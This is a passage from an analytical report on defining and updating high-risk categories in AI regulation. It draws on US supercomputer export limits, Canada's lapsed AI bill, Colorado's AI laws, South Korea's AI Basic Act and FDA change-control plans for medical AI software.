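| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit | Time since previous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 | about 2 years |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 4.7 | under 2 years |
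| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 | 45 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 | 6 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 | 5 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 | 12 months |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) | roughly 7 | 49 months |

The last multiple is only an estimate, because MTOPS and weighted teraflops are calculated differently. It relies on a Commerce Department table, *License Exceptions TSR and APP Levels*, that lists 190,000 MTOPS beside 0.1 weighted teraflops.

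Between 1992 and January 2002 the limit rose 974-fold, or about one doubling a year. Ordinary computers improved at a similar pace. The desktops of 2001 were 5 to 15 times as fast as a 1998 personal computer with a Pentium II chip, which GAO rated at about 408 MTOPS. The limit rose 12-fold over the same three years. It was about 17 times the rating of that Pentium II computer in 1998, and about 29 times the rating of Intel's new Itanium chip in early 2002.

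Officials had little choice but to raise the limit, because at the 1992 level an American shop would have needed a licence to send that Pentium computer abroad. They still had to decide how far to raise it and on what evidence. Their timing was erratic, with no change for almost four years and then four increases announced in 18 months.

### What the notice to Congress did

In 1997 members of Congress learned that Russian and Chinese military research sites had obtained American supercomputers. In the best-known case, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

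Congress responded in the defence authorisation law for 1998, which the president signed in November 1997. The Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997) describes three changes. Before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country without a licence, a company had to notify the government, which had ten days to review the sale. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, the president had to report to Congress and wait 180 days. Officials also had to check the computers after delivery.

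The president's report had to cover whether other countries already sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security.

The 180-day wait applied to the notification level, so the licence limit for civilian buyers could rise at once. According to the rule in the Federal Register (1999), that limit rose from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS in the summer of 1999, while the military limit stayed at 2,000 until 23 January 2000. The wait therefore delayed sales to military buyers, but for a civilian buyer such as the weather office, it mostly extended the period in which the seller had to file a notice.

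Because of the delay, one new notification level lasted only 22 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006), a page of Commerce Department notices, gives the dates. The president reported to Congress in August 2000 that he was raising the notification level to 28,000 MTOPS, but the new level did not take effect until 26 February 2001, when the licence limit was already 85,000. On 20 March the notification level rose to 85,000 too. This second change came faster because Congress had cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

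The law gave Congress time to react, but not the veto that Parliament and the Council have over delegated acts. Congress would have had to pass another law to stop an increase, and all the increases went ahead. The law's requirement to give reasons was probably more useful, because GAO could check them.

### Security analysis or market forecasts?

GAO found the reasons for raising the threshold inadequate each time. The 1995 increase relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be so common by 1997 that nobody could control them. GAO found no empirical evidence for that conclusion. The government had also asked for an assessment of what countries such as China could do with the machines, but the study didn't include one because officials had too little information. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 report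 to Congress covered only 22 of 172 known military uses at the new level.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS had the weakest justification. Computer companies had told officials that servers with 32 Itanium chips would be widely available in early 2002, and the president's report named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one made such a server. Defense Department officials acknowledged that they had based the number on the market and on what they thought they could control. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the department's computing needs.

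The Commerce Department replied that the forecast had been premature but that the trend was real. It had earlier dismissed GAO's focus on foreign suppliers as a Cold War idea, since computers now moved easily through global markets. This is a reasonable point about enforcement, but wider sales don't make a computer less useful for designing weapons. In April 2001, when the limit was already 85,000 MTOPS, a Department of Energy report concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's warhead designers.

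The licences stopped few sales, however. In 2001 companies applied to export 16 computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved all but one. Raising the limit mainly meant that the government could no longer attach conditions to sales, such as where the buyer had to keep the machine. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) makes the same point about the last increase. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would have needed no licence under the new limit.

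The Defense Department answered that many of those 29 were already obsolete or soon would be, and that a full list of military uses was impractical because technology changed so quickly. GAO replied that a computer the Pentagon no longer wants may still be useful to a foreign weapons laboratory, and that nobody had told Congress the required analysis was impractical or asked it to change the law. GAO's argument is stronger. An authority that cannot do the analysis a law requires should ask for a different test rather than keep submitting incomplete answers.

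### Clusters and an outdated measure

A buyer could also get around the limit by clustering, or linking many ordinary computers to work on one problem. In 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, engineers had already built clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost. GAO concluded that the whole system of controls was ineffective because it covered individual machines.

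Government departments disagreed about how much clustering mattered. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis found that clusters could not match large stand-alone computers. Clusters are harder to run than to build, and some problems do not divide into parts that many machines can solve at once. The State Department thought that clusters could do the vast majority of the work. Both claims are plausible, and together they suggest that the limits meant more time and labour for a determined buyer but rarely denied it a capability.

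MTOPS ratings also left out how quickly a computer fetched data from memory and how quickly its parts exchanged information, so real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that two expert groups, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called for abolishing MTOPS in 2001. The Center thought no other measure of hardware would work either, while the Board preferred to control software. Supporters of MTOPS answered that an imperfect common standard was better than none.

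GAO also collected proposals for a limit that would adjust automatically. Sandia National Laboratory suggested setting it at a multiple of the speed of a single mass-produced chip. Others suggested requiring a licence for any computer fast enough for the Top 500, a public ranking of the world's most powerful computers. One official objected that an index based on sales would not take national security into account. That is true, but officials already based the limits on sales forecasts, and an index would at least have used actual sales.

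In 2002 the Commerce Department maintained that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the law. A panel of experts agreed on a successor, adjusted peak performance, in 2004, and President Bush introduced it in February 2006 with a notice under the 1998 law. The new measure, expressed in weighted teraflops, counts trillions of floating-point operations per second. It gives extra weight to vector processors, which perform one calculation on many numbers at once and were typical of specialised supercomputers. GAO could not establish why officials had set the threshold at 0.75 weighted teraflops, because they had not documented the steps.

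### A use-based test that failed

From 1996 to 2000, the Tier 3 rules also included a simple form of use-based classification, with a lower limit for military buyers and uses. At first, sellers had to decide whether a buyer was military or civilian. Some industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to do this, particularly in China, where a civilian firm might have close ties to the army. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a computer without a licence to an institute in Changsha that did weapons research for the Chinese military.

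Inspections could not make up for this, because an inspector could confirm that the computer was still in the weather office but not that its owners used it only for the weather. Inspectors often could not visit at all, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks in China were outstanding. The government had dropped the distinction between civil and military buyers in October 2000, as the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) records.

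AI regulators have an easier task than export officials did in some respects. European inspectors can check a European supermarket that uses AI to rank job applicants, whereas export officials often couldn't inspect a foreign weapons laboratory, which had strong reasons to lie. But general assistants pose the same problem as the computer in the weather office, because they look the same whatever people use them for.

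### What carries over to AI

As chips got faster, more ordinary computers exceeded the American export limit. A law that lists uses doesn't have this problem, because software for sorting CVs stays on the list when models improve. The EU's computing threshold for models is much closer to the American export limit than a list of uses is.

The wide availability of fast computers was the usual reason for raising the export limit. This is a good reason to relax an export control, since refusing to sell a computer achieves little if the buyer can get an equally fast one elsewhere. The same argument would be wrong for Annex III, because a hiring tool that every employer can buy affects more applicants, which strengthens the case for testing it. The argument partly holds for the most capable general-purpose models. Protecting a model from thieves matters less once anyone can download an equally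 capable one, but its maker can still limit what its own customers do with it.

The American record also shows that an authority can update a numerical threshold quickly when an influential group wants it changed. The 2002 increase began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies. AI developers just above the EU's threshold have a similar reason to ask for an increase, and no industry would profit from a reduction. Tenants who want a new entry in Annex III are unlikely to have as much influence, so the Commission will probably hear more from those who want lighter rules.

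Replacing the measure took much longer than changing the number. MTOPS lasted 15 years, although in 1995 the Stanford study had called it a poor basis for export controls. The AI Act is better designed in this respect, since the Commission can add benchmarks to the computing threshold by delegated act. But a duty to justify changes may not ensure good decisions. GAO criticised the reasons given for the American increases for eight years, but the limits still rose on schedule because even an inadequate report started the waiting period.

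## Canada, Colorado and South Korea: three other ways to define high-risk uses

Legislators who write AI laws have to decide whether to let anyone else change the list of high-risk uses, the way American presidents could raise the limit on computer exports without a vote in Congress. The EU lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. Canada's government proposed a law with no list and intended to write one later. Colorado's legislature wrote a list and kept the power to change it, while South Korea's wrote one that the government can extend by decree.

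### Canada: a category to fill in later

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Most of the AI duties applied to "high-impact" systems, according to the law firm Cassels. The bill defined these as systems that met criteria set in regulations. The government planned to write those regulations after Parliament passed the law, and expected this to take at least two years.

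The plan had a reasonable basis, since a government can usually change a regulation much faster than a statute and can consult the affected industries before settling the details. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the bill's introduction in June 2022, so a list in the original text might soon have needed revision.

But members of Parliament had to vote on duties and penalties without knowing which systems they would cover. Banks and civil-liberties groups could not tell whether systems such as loan software and police face recognition were high-impact. Another law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, noted this uncertainty. Some critics also saw a conflict of interest, because the minister responsible for the rules was also responsible for promoting Canadian industry.

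In September 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the House of Commons industry committee that the government was willing to amend the bill. Two days later, opposition members interrupted a hearing with the privacy commissioner to demand the amendments, as Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023) reports. The committee received the full text on 28 November, in a letter from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). According to the letter, people had asked most consistently for clarity since the bill was introduced.

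The amendments listed seven classes of high-impact use:

- employment, from recruitment to dismissal;
- deciding whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and in what order;
- using biometric data to identify people without their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
- moderating and ranking content on online platforms;
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which already had their own rules;
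- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
- police work.

The class on services was much broader than anything in Annex III. It would have covered tenant screening, telephone contracts and car insurance, which all came up as possible gaps in the EU's first review. It would apparently also have covered a pizzeria's software that decides whose order goes out first. Companies complained about this breadth, and the government answered that duties would scale with risk, so a low-risk use would need little effort. But even a low-risk system would have needed an assessment, records and a written accountability framework.

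Cabinet could have added, changed or deleted whole classes by regulation. It would have had to consider how severe and widespread the harm was, who suffered it and whether other laws already dealt with it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada compared this power to those in existing laws on hazardous products and dangerous goods, whose schedules the government can also change. The power was wider than the European Commission's, because cabinet could have created a new class for companion chatbots or deleted the one on police work without a vote in Parliament.

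### When an updated model counts as a new one

The Canadian amendments would also have given makers of general-purpose systems their own duties. Before releasing a chat assistant, its maker would have had to assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause, test its safeguards and have a qualified outsider check its compliance. The assistant would also have counted as high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a listed class. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada expected many makers to take steps to prevent such uses.

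Under an unusual provision, an updated assistant would have counted as a new system if it created different risks, if its safeguards might work less well or if the public description of its abilities was no longer accurate. The maker would then have had to repeat the whole process, including the outside check, so the duties would have kept pace with the technology without anyone amending a list.

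Makers update assistants every few months, and almost any substantial improvement makes the old description inaccurate. A company might have needed several outside checks a year, or it might have written descriptions so vague that they never went out of date. The detailed regulations could have reduced the problem, but the government never got to write them.

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and ended the parliamentary session. Bill C-27 was still in committee and lapsed, as unfinished government bills do when a session ends. The missing list was only one reason for the slow progress. The bill's privacy half was also contested, and in April 2024 a group of organisations called the committee's study of the AI part hasty and confusing, and asked the government to start that part again. The government had left the category open so that the law could adapt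 more quickly. That choice probably delayed the bill, because Parliament waited 17 months for a list that the government could have proposed at the start.

### Colorado's 2024 law: defining the decision

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. The law covered any AI system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", as quoted in JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a person's access to education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the terms they got. AI was a substantial factor if its output helped make the decision and could alter the result.

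Colorado's category therefore depended on the decision, whatever kind of score the software produced. This avoids the European difficulty with tenant screening. A score predicting whether a tenant will pay the rent and one predicting whether they will be noisy both help decide who gets a flat, so Colorado's law would have covered both.

Colorado's law excluded narrow procedural tasks and many everyday tools, such as calculators, spell-checkers and spam filters. It also excluded chat assistants that answered questions and had a usage policy against discriminatory or harmful content. But these tools, including chat assistants, lost their exclusion if they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

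Suppose a Colorado supermarket had asked an AI assistant to pick the best five of forty applicants for a cashier's job. The ranking could clearly affect who was hired, so the assistant would have been high-risk for that use. This would have protected the applicants, but the exclusion gave the assistant's maker very little certainty. It did not apply if somebody used the assistant for an important decision, and the maker often could not know whether anybody had.

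### Two years of delay, mostly over cost

Polis signed the bill despite worrying about its effect on an industry that was driving technological progress in the state, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law*. The duties were to begin in February 2026. Legislators tried to amend the law in 2025 but only managed to postpone the start to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. That same day, xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, asked the court to pause enforcement, and a judge agreed three days later. With about two weeks left in its session, the legislature took up a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May.

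Most of the objections to Colorado's original act concerned cost. It would have required companies to assess the impact of each system, and developers to publish how they evaluated their systems and reduced bias. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to worries about overregulation, including pressure from the Trump administration. xAI objected on constitutional grounds, including that Colorado was regulating commerce outside its borders.

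None of these objections depends on the list of uses going out of date. Legislators kept nearly all of the list, which is the best evidence that it hadn't. The 2026 law covers seven of the original eight kinds of decision, dropping only legal services. Wang and colleagues cite the 2024 law when they argue that one set of rules can cover decision-making tools in many fields. The 2026 rewrite supports them on this point, since two years of lobbying greatly reduced the duties but hardly changed the fields.

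Changing technology caused more trouble at the boundaries of the category. Legislators had to decide when a general tool falls outside it, and how much a person can rely on software before it counts as influencing the decision. They rewrote both parts of the definition in 2026.

### The 2026 law and the chat assistant

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The new wording seems to require less influence than "substantial factor" did, but the new law imposes lighter duties.

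The supermarket must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. If it turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, where this is commercially reasonable. Companies that market software for such decisions must document its uses and limits, and tell their customers about updates likely to change its results. A firm that puts a new model into its hiring tool would probably have to notify its customers. This takes much less work than Canada's repeated assessments, but a notice doesn't show whether the new version is fair.

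Software that a person uses only to summarise, organise or translate information for human review is exempt. If the supermarket's manager asks the assistant for a one-paragraph summary of each application, the law doesn't apply. If she asks for the best five, it probably does, unless the assistant qualifies for a separate exclusion for conversational tools. That exclusion has two conditions:

- no person has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision;
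- an acceptable-use policy prohibits people from using its output in one.

An assistant's maker can meet the second condition by adding a sentence to its terms. The first is harder to interpret, and no court has decided whose intentions count. The law refers to the intentions of "a person", and a supermarket manager who asks the assistant to rank job applicants is a person who intends to use the ranking for hiring. Counting the manager's intentions therefore fits the wording better than counting only the maker's. If only the maker's counted, the supermarket could rank applicants in breach of the terms and have no duties to them under the law, so it would benefit from breaking the maker's rules.

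Under that reading, Colorado handles the general assistant better than the EU does in one respect. A European supermarket that changes an assistant's purpose may take on all the duties of a provider. A supermarket in Colorado would owe applicants a notice, an explanation and perhaps a review of the decision, all of which it could manage. But nobody has to test whether the assistant rates older applicants lower. Existing discrimination law still applies, but an applicant would have to find the evidence.

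The Colorado test may also work better for AI agents, because it depends on how the software's output affected a decision. If an agent told to clear an inbox sends refusals to 35 job applicants, it has affected 35 hiring decisions, even if nobody intended that. The maker or the supermarket could still argue that the exclusion for conversational tools applies because nobody meant the agent to screen applicants.

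### How much influence is enough?

The legislature left much of this definition to the attorney general, who may adopt rules on what "materially influence" means. He cannot add to the law's seven kinds of decisions, but his rules could determine how many tools the law covers.

In August 2026 he asked for comments on two standards, set out in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The first would exempt software only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The second would also exempt software if other information played a significantly larger role. If the manager read all forty applications carefully and then glanced at the assistant's ranking, the first standard would probably cover the ranking, but the second might not.

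The attorney general's October draft adopted the second standard, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), which welcomed the choice. The August notice describes a minor factor under this standard as one that is "not a substantial factor". The draft therefore seems to bring back the test the legislature had just replaced. A court might find this hard to reconcile with a statute that requires only a more than trivial influence.

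Both standards presume that a ranking influenced the manager if she looked at it and her decision matches it, though the supermarket can show otherwise. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful manager will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, and the presumption will apply more often as tools improve. But people also tend to rely more on tools that are usually right, and a rejected applicant can't find out what the manager was thinking. It seems fair to ask the supermarket for evidence, as long as a short record of the manager's own assessment is enough.

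The Chamber's other complaints are mostly about cost and timing. It wants an estimate of what compliance will cost, and at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. EPIC, a privacy organisation, reports that in October consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The attorney general also has to decide who is responsible when an employer relies on a ranking from a staffing agency that runs the software itself, because the statute does not explicitly cover this.

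### What applies in Colorado in December 2026

In practice, companies face no enforceable duties under either version. The replacement takes effect and repeals the 2024 law on 1 January 2027, so it seems the 2024 law has not yet been repealed. But the attorney general agreed in court not to enforce it, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes it as "never implemented".

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January, but had apparently not published a final version by early December. He told the court in April that he would not enforce a replacement law until its rules were finished, so missing the deadline could delay enforcement again.

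Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 he must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation before he sues. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time post. The governor signed the earlier law in 2024, but more than two and a half years later, in December 2026, it will still not protect a person who loses a job or a flat because of software, and the new law may not help them much.

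### South Korea: a list that the government can extend

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 2 defines high-impact AI as AI that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and that operates in one of ten areas:

- energy supply;
- drinking water;
- health-care services;
- medical devices;
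- nuclear materials and facilities;
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations;
- judgements with a major effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan decisions;
- transport;
- decisions by public bodies, such as who qualifies for a public service;
- assessing school pupils.

The South Korean government can add other areas by presidential decree if AI used in them could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. This power is broader than the European Commission's because it is not limited to existing areas and the National Assembly does not have to approve a decree. The first decree does not appear to have added any areas.

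In South Korea, a system is high-impact only if it operates in a listed area and has a significant effect, so a program that orders stationery for a power station doesn't qualify. This test is more accurate than a list of areas alone, but harder to apply. A company must check before launch whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. Under the decree, the ministry normally has 30 days to reply and can take another 30.

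The EU's AI Act has no comparable procedure. A European firm that thinks its CV software qualifies for an exception records its reasons and waits to see whether an authority agrees, while a Korean firm can get an official answer within two months. The Korean procedure is most useful for products with a single use, because a general assistant's effects depend on what users ask it to do. An answer may also become outdated once the maker replaces the underlying model.

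South Korea's law classifies powerful models separately. Article 32 requires safety measures for high-performance AI, and Articles 33 to 35 deal with high-impact AI. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that a system can fall under both. The threshold for high-performance AI is 10^26 FLOP of training computation, according to AlgeriaTech, which is ten times the EU's figure and will become outdated in much the same way. Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) reports that Korean officials called these safety duties for frontier models a world first, although the EU's duties for its most capable models had applied since August 2025.

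### A law with its fines suspended

The ministry had drafted the decree by September 2025 and finalised it in December without major changes. It rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves but promised to enforce them flexibly, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025).

Accounts of the grace period differ. AlgeriaTech reports that only fines are on hold, until 22 January 2027, and that the ministry can still investigate companies and order them to change. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reports a pause of at least one year for both fines and fact-finding investigations. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim also gives at least a year. The broader pause that Yoo describes is probably closer to what companies have experienced. By early December, there was no clear sign that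 the ministry would start imposing fines in January. The fines are small, at no more than 30 million won (about $20,000) per violation.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government used the decree to weaken the Act by postponing its consequences and narrowing its reach. The ministry's own documents say the grace period aims for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The criticism seems fair for the first year. The government can reply that it set up a support desk so companies could learn the rules before facing penalties for mistakes.

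The Act's narrow reach may matter more than the grace period because it could last longer. When the Act took effect, Korean press reports described the ministry as treating high-impact AI as systems that decide without human intervention. By that definition, no service in the country yet qualified, though highly automated cars might in future. A Korean supermarket whose manager chooses from the assistant's ranking of applicants would then fall outside the category, even though the statute names hiring. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, such a ranking remains high-risk even if a person makes the final choice.

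Minbyun, an association of Korean lawyers, complained that exceptions for human involvement left large loopholes. It also objected that the "users" whom the Act protects are often the hospitals and banks that buy AI, not the patients and borrowers it affects. There is little evidence from enforcement yet, so it is hard to tell how the ministry will treat a disputed case.

### Speed, certainty and democratic control

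| Law | Uses in the original text | Who can add a use | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's bill | None; seven classes proposed 17 months later | Cabinet, by regulation (as proposed in 2023) | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Seven kinds of decision | Only the legislature | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's Act | Ten areas | The government, by presidential decree | In force, with fines suspended |

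On paper, Canada and South Korea can add a high-risk use fastest. The Korean decree took effect about four months after its September draft, so South Korea could probably make a new area binding faster than the EU could add an entry to Annex III. But Canada never passed its law, and South Korea does not seem to have used its power to add uses yet.

Colorado cannot add high-risk uses without passing a law, but it still responded to companion chatbots before Canada or South Korea did. Its legislature passed a Chatbot Safety Act in May 2026, in the same session as the replacement AI law. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators will have to protect teenage users from simulated emotional dependence from 1 January 2027. A state legislature that meets every year can add a use fairly quickly when its members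 agree. The 2024 AI law took so long to replace because members disagreed about who should bear the costs, and a power to add new uses would not have settled that disagreement.

South Korea gives companies the most certainty, at least for products with a single purpose, because they can ask the ministry before launch whether a product is covered. Companies in Colorado know which decisions the law covers, but not yet how much an AI system must influence a decision for the law to apply. Canada's original bill offered almost no certainty on either point, and its later list was clear about hiring but vague about services.

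Democratic control depends on more than who writes the list of high-risk uses, because officials in Colorado and South Korea can substantially change the law's reach without changing the list. Colorado's legislators chose every kind of decision the law covers, but the attorney general's reading of "materially influence" could exempt many of the tools employers use for those decisions. South Korea's legislators listed hiring, but the ministry's narrow view of automation may exclude most hiring software. Colorado at least requires public notice, written comments and a hearing before its attorney general can change the law's reach by rule, and he must report to legislators on his enforcement in January 2028 and January 2029. Canada's cabinet would have had to weigh set criteria before changing a class, but Parliament would not have voted on the change.

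## Medical software in the United States: approving changes in advance

Canada's lapsed bill would have required the maker of a chat assistant to arrange a new outside check after almost every substantial update. The United States has a similar rule for most of the riskier medical devices. Their makers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell them, and again for any change that could significantly affect safety. This suits a hip implant, which may stay the same for years, better than software that its maker retrains every few months. American law now lets the maker describe future changes in its first application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

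### From intended use to a risk class

A product is a medical device under American law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or functions of the body. Software that compares two photographs is a device if its maker sells it for tracking a suspicious mole, but not if it is sold for finding duplicate pictures. The FDA infers intention mainly from the maker's claims, much as EU regulators do with intended purpose.

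Since the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, the FDA has sorted devices into three classes by risk:

- Class I, such as bandages: the maker must follow general rules on registration, labelling and good manufacturing practice.
- Class II, including most software that reads medical images: the maker must also meet special controls for that type of device, such as particular tests.
- Class III, such as pacemakers: the maker must normally prove safety and effectiveness in a full application for premarket approval.

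Most makers of Class II devices use a shorter route called 510(k). They show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety.

Regulators can fit new technology into old categories. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that talks to people with type 2 diabetes and tells them how much insulin to take. The clearance letter (FDA, 2025) places it under a lung-function regulation titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". The predicate, the existing device to which UpDoc was compared, was an older insulin calculator. The review took 85 days.

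A new kind of device has no predicate, so it starts in Class III. Its maker can ask for a De Novo classification, and the FDA moves the device to Class I or II if general or special controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. Later products can then use it as their predicate. This lets the FDA create a new category without a vote in Congress.

The maker of a new medical device has a strong reason to ask for a category, because the device otherwise falls into the strictest class. The EU's AI Act has the opposite default, so a company that sells tenant-screening software has no reason to ask the Commission to list it. But the US default applies only to products with a medical purpose.

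### What a change control plan contains

The maker of a 510(k) device normally needs a new clearance for a major change to the intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can easily meet that test, even if the only aim is to reduce its mistakes.

In April 2019 the FDA proposed a way round this, called a predetermined change control plan. It didn't have to wait for a statute to try the idea, and authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, 44 months after the proposal, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

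Detailed advice for AI came later, in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August, is the current version. It keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker plans and the performance it expects from each.
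- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the pass marks.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks.

A plan can cover updates that engineers install by hand or that the software makes automatically. The FDA recommends using the label to tell users about the plan, since an update may change how well the device works. Unlike the guidance, section 515C is binding, and the agency has to authorise the plan together with the device.

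The usual rules apply to changes outside the plan and to planned changes that the maker carries out differently. In one hypothetical FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the retraining, but the company has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the protocol's, so it needs a new submission. Departing from a plan can make a device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale.

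Congress also requires a company that uses a device with a plan as its predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, rather than a version later changed under the plan. Small updates therefore can't lower the standard for the next product.

### Retraining an X-ray tool

Another of the FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. A tube in the lung instead of the stomach can kill a patient, so the software moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. Its maker wants to retrain it on new images and make it work with more X-ray machines.

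Suppose the original version finds 90% of misplaced tubes and the plan's target is 95%. The protocol has to set the size of the test as well as the target. If the retrained version finds 95 of 100 misplaced tubes, its true rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%, so it may not have improved. If it finds 950 of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 93% to 96%. The FDA wants test images that are new to the model, generally from several hospitals that did not supply training images. If the retrained version passes this test and performs equally well on the new machines, the maker can release the update, change the label and file the records.

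Now suppose the maker uses the same images to train the software to spot a collapsed lung as well. In the FDA's example, the new function is just as accurate as the old one, but the maker still needs a new submission because the plan did not include that function. A version of a skin-lesion tool for patients would also need a new submission, even if it analysed the photographs the same way as the version for doctors, because use by patients creates new risks.

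The example closest to general-purpose AI is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. After retraining, the maker notices that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker didn't plan this ability and can't add it to the device's stated uses without another review. One unplanned ability is manageable for a single-purpose monitor, but a new version of a general assistant may bring hundreds.

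### One plan in practice

It is hard to tell how common these plans are. The Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but that total includes devices with and without a plan. There is little public evidence on whether most plans are as specific as the FDA recommends.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes in some detail one set of changes approved in advance. The company may adjust default blood-sugar ranges, add newly approved insulins, translate the app into languages such as Spanish and import readings from new sources. Every update must pass all automated tests. Imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

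These requirements are strict and easy to check. But the plan also lets the company add dosing for meals, including carbohydrate counting, provided this doesn't alter "core clinical decision-making". That looks like a bigger change than a translation, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it meets the condition. The public summary is also incomplete, since the FDA counts six categories of change in it but lists only five.

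### Has the FDA authorised a language model?

UpDoc's maker describes the app as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The language model handles the conversation, while a locked algorithm calculates doses under a plan the patient's doctor has set. Yet the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI.

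The two statements are compatible if the department counts only devices whose medical output comes from a generative model. The FDA's summary of UpDoc mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. If the company's description is accurate, the agency has cleared a product that contains a language model. But as of early December 2026, it doesn't seem to have authorised a language model to make medical judgements. It has given "breakthrough" status to a few generative tools, including two that draft radiology reports, but that status doesn't allow them to be sold.

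Keeping the model away from the dosing logic removes much of the danger, but if a patient says "115" and the model records "150", even a reliable algorithm will work from the wrong blood-sugar reading. The summary describes tests of the software and its usability but no clinical study. The changes it lists do not include replacing the language model, so the company may need a new clearance if a different model could significantly affect safety.

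### Chatbots without a medical claim

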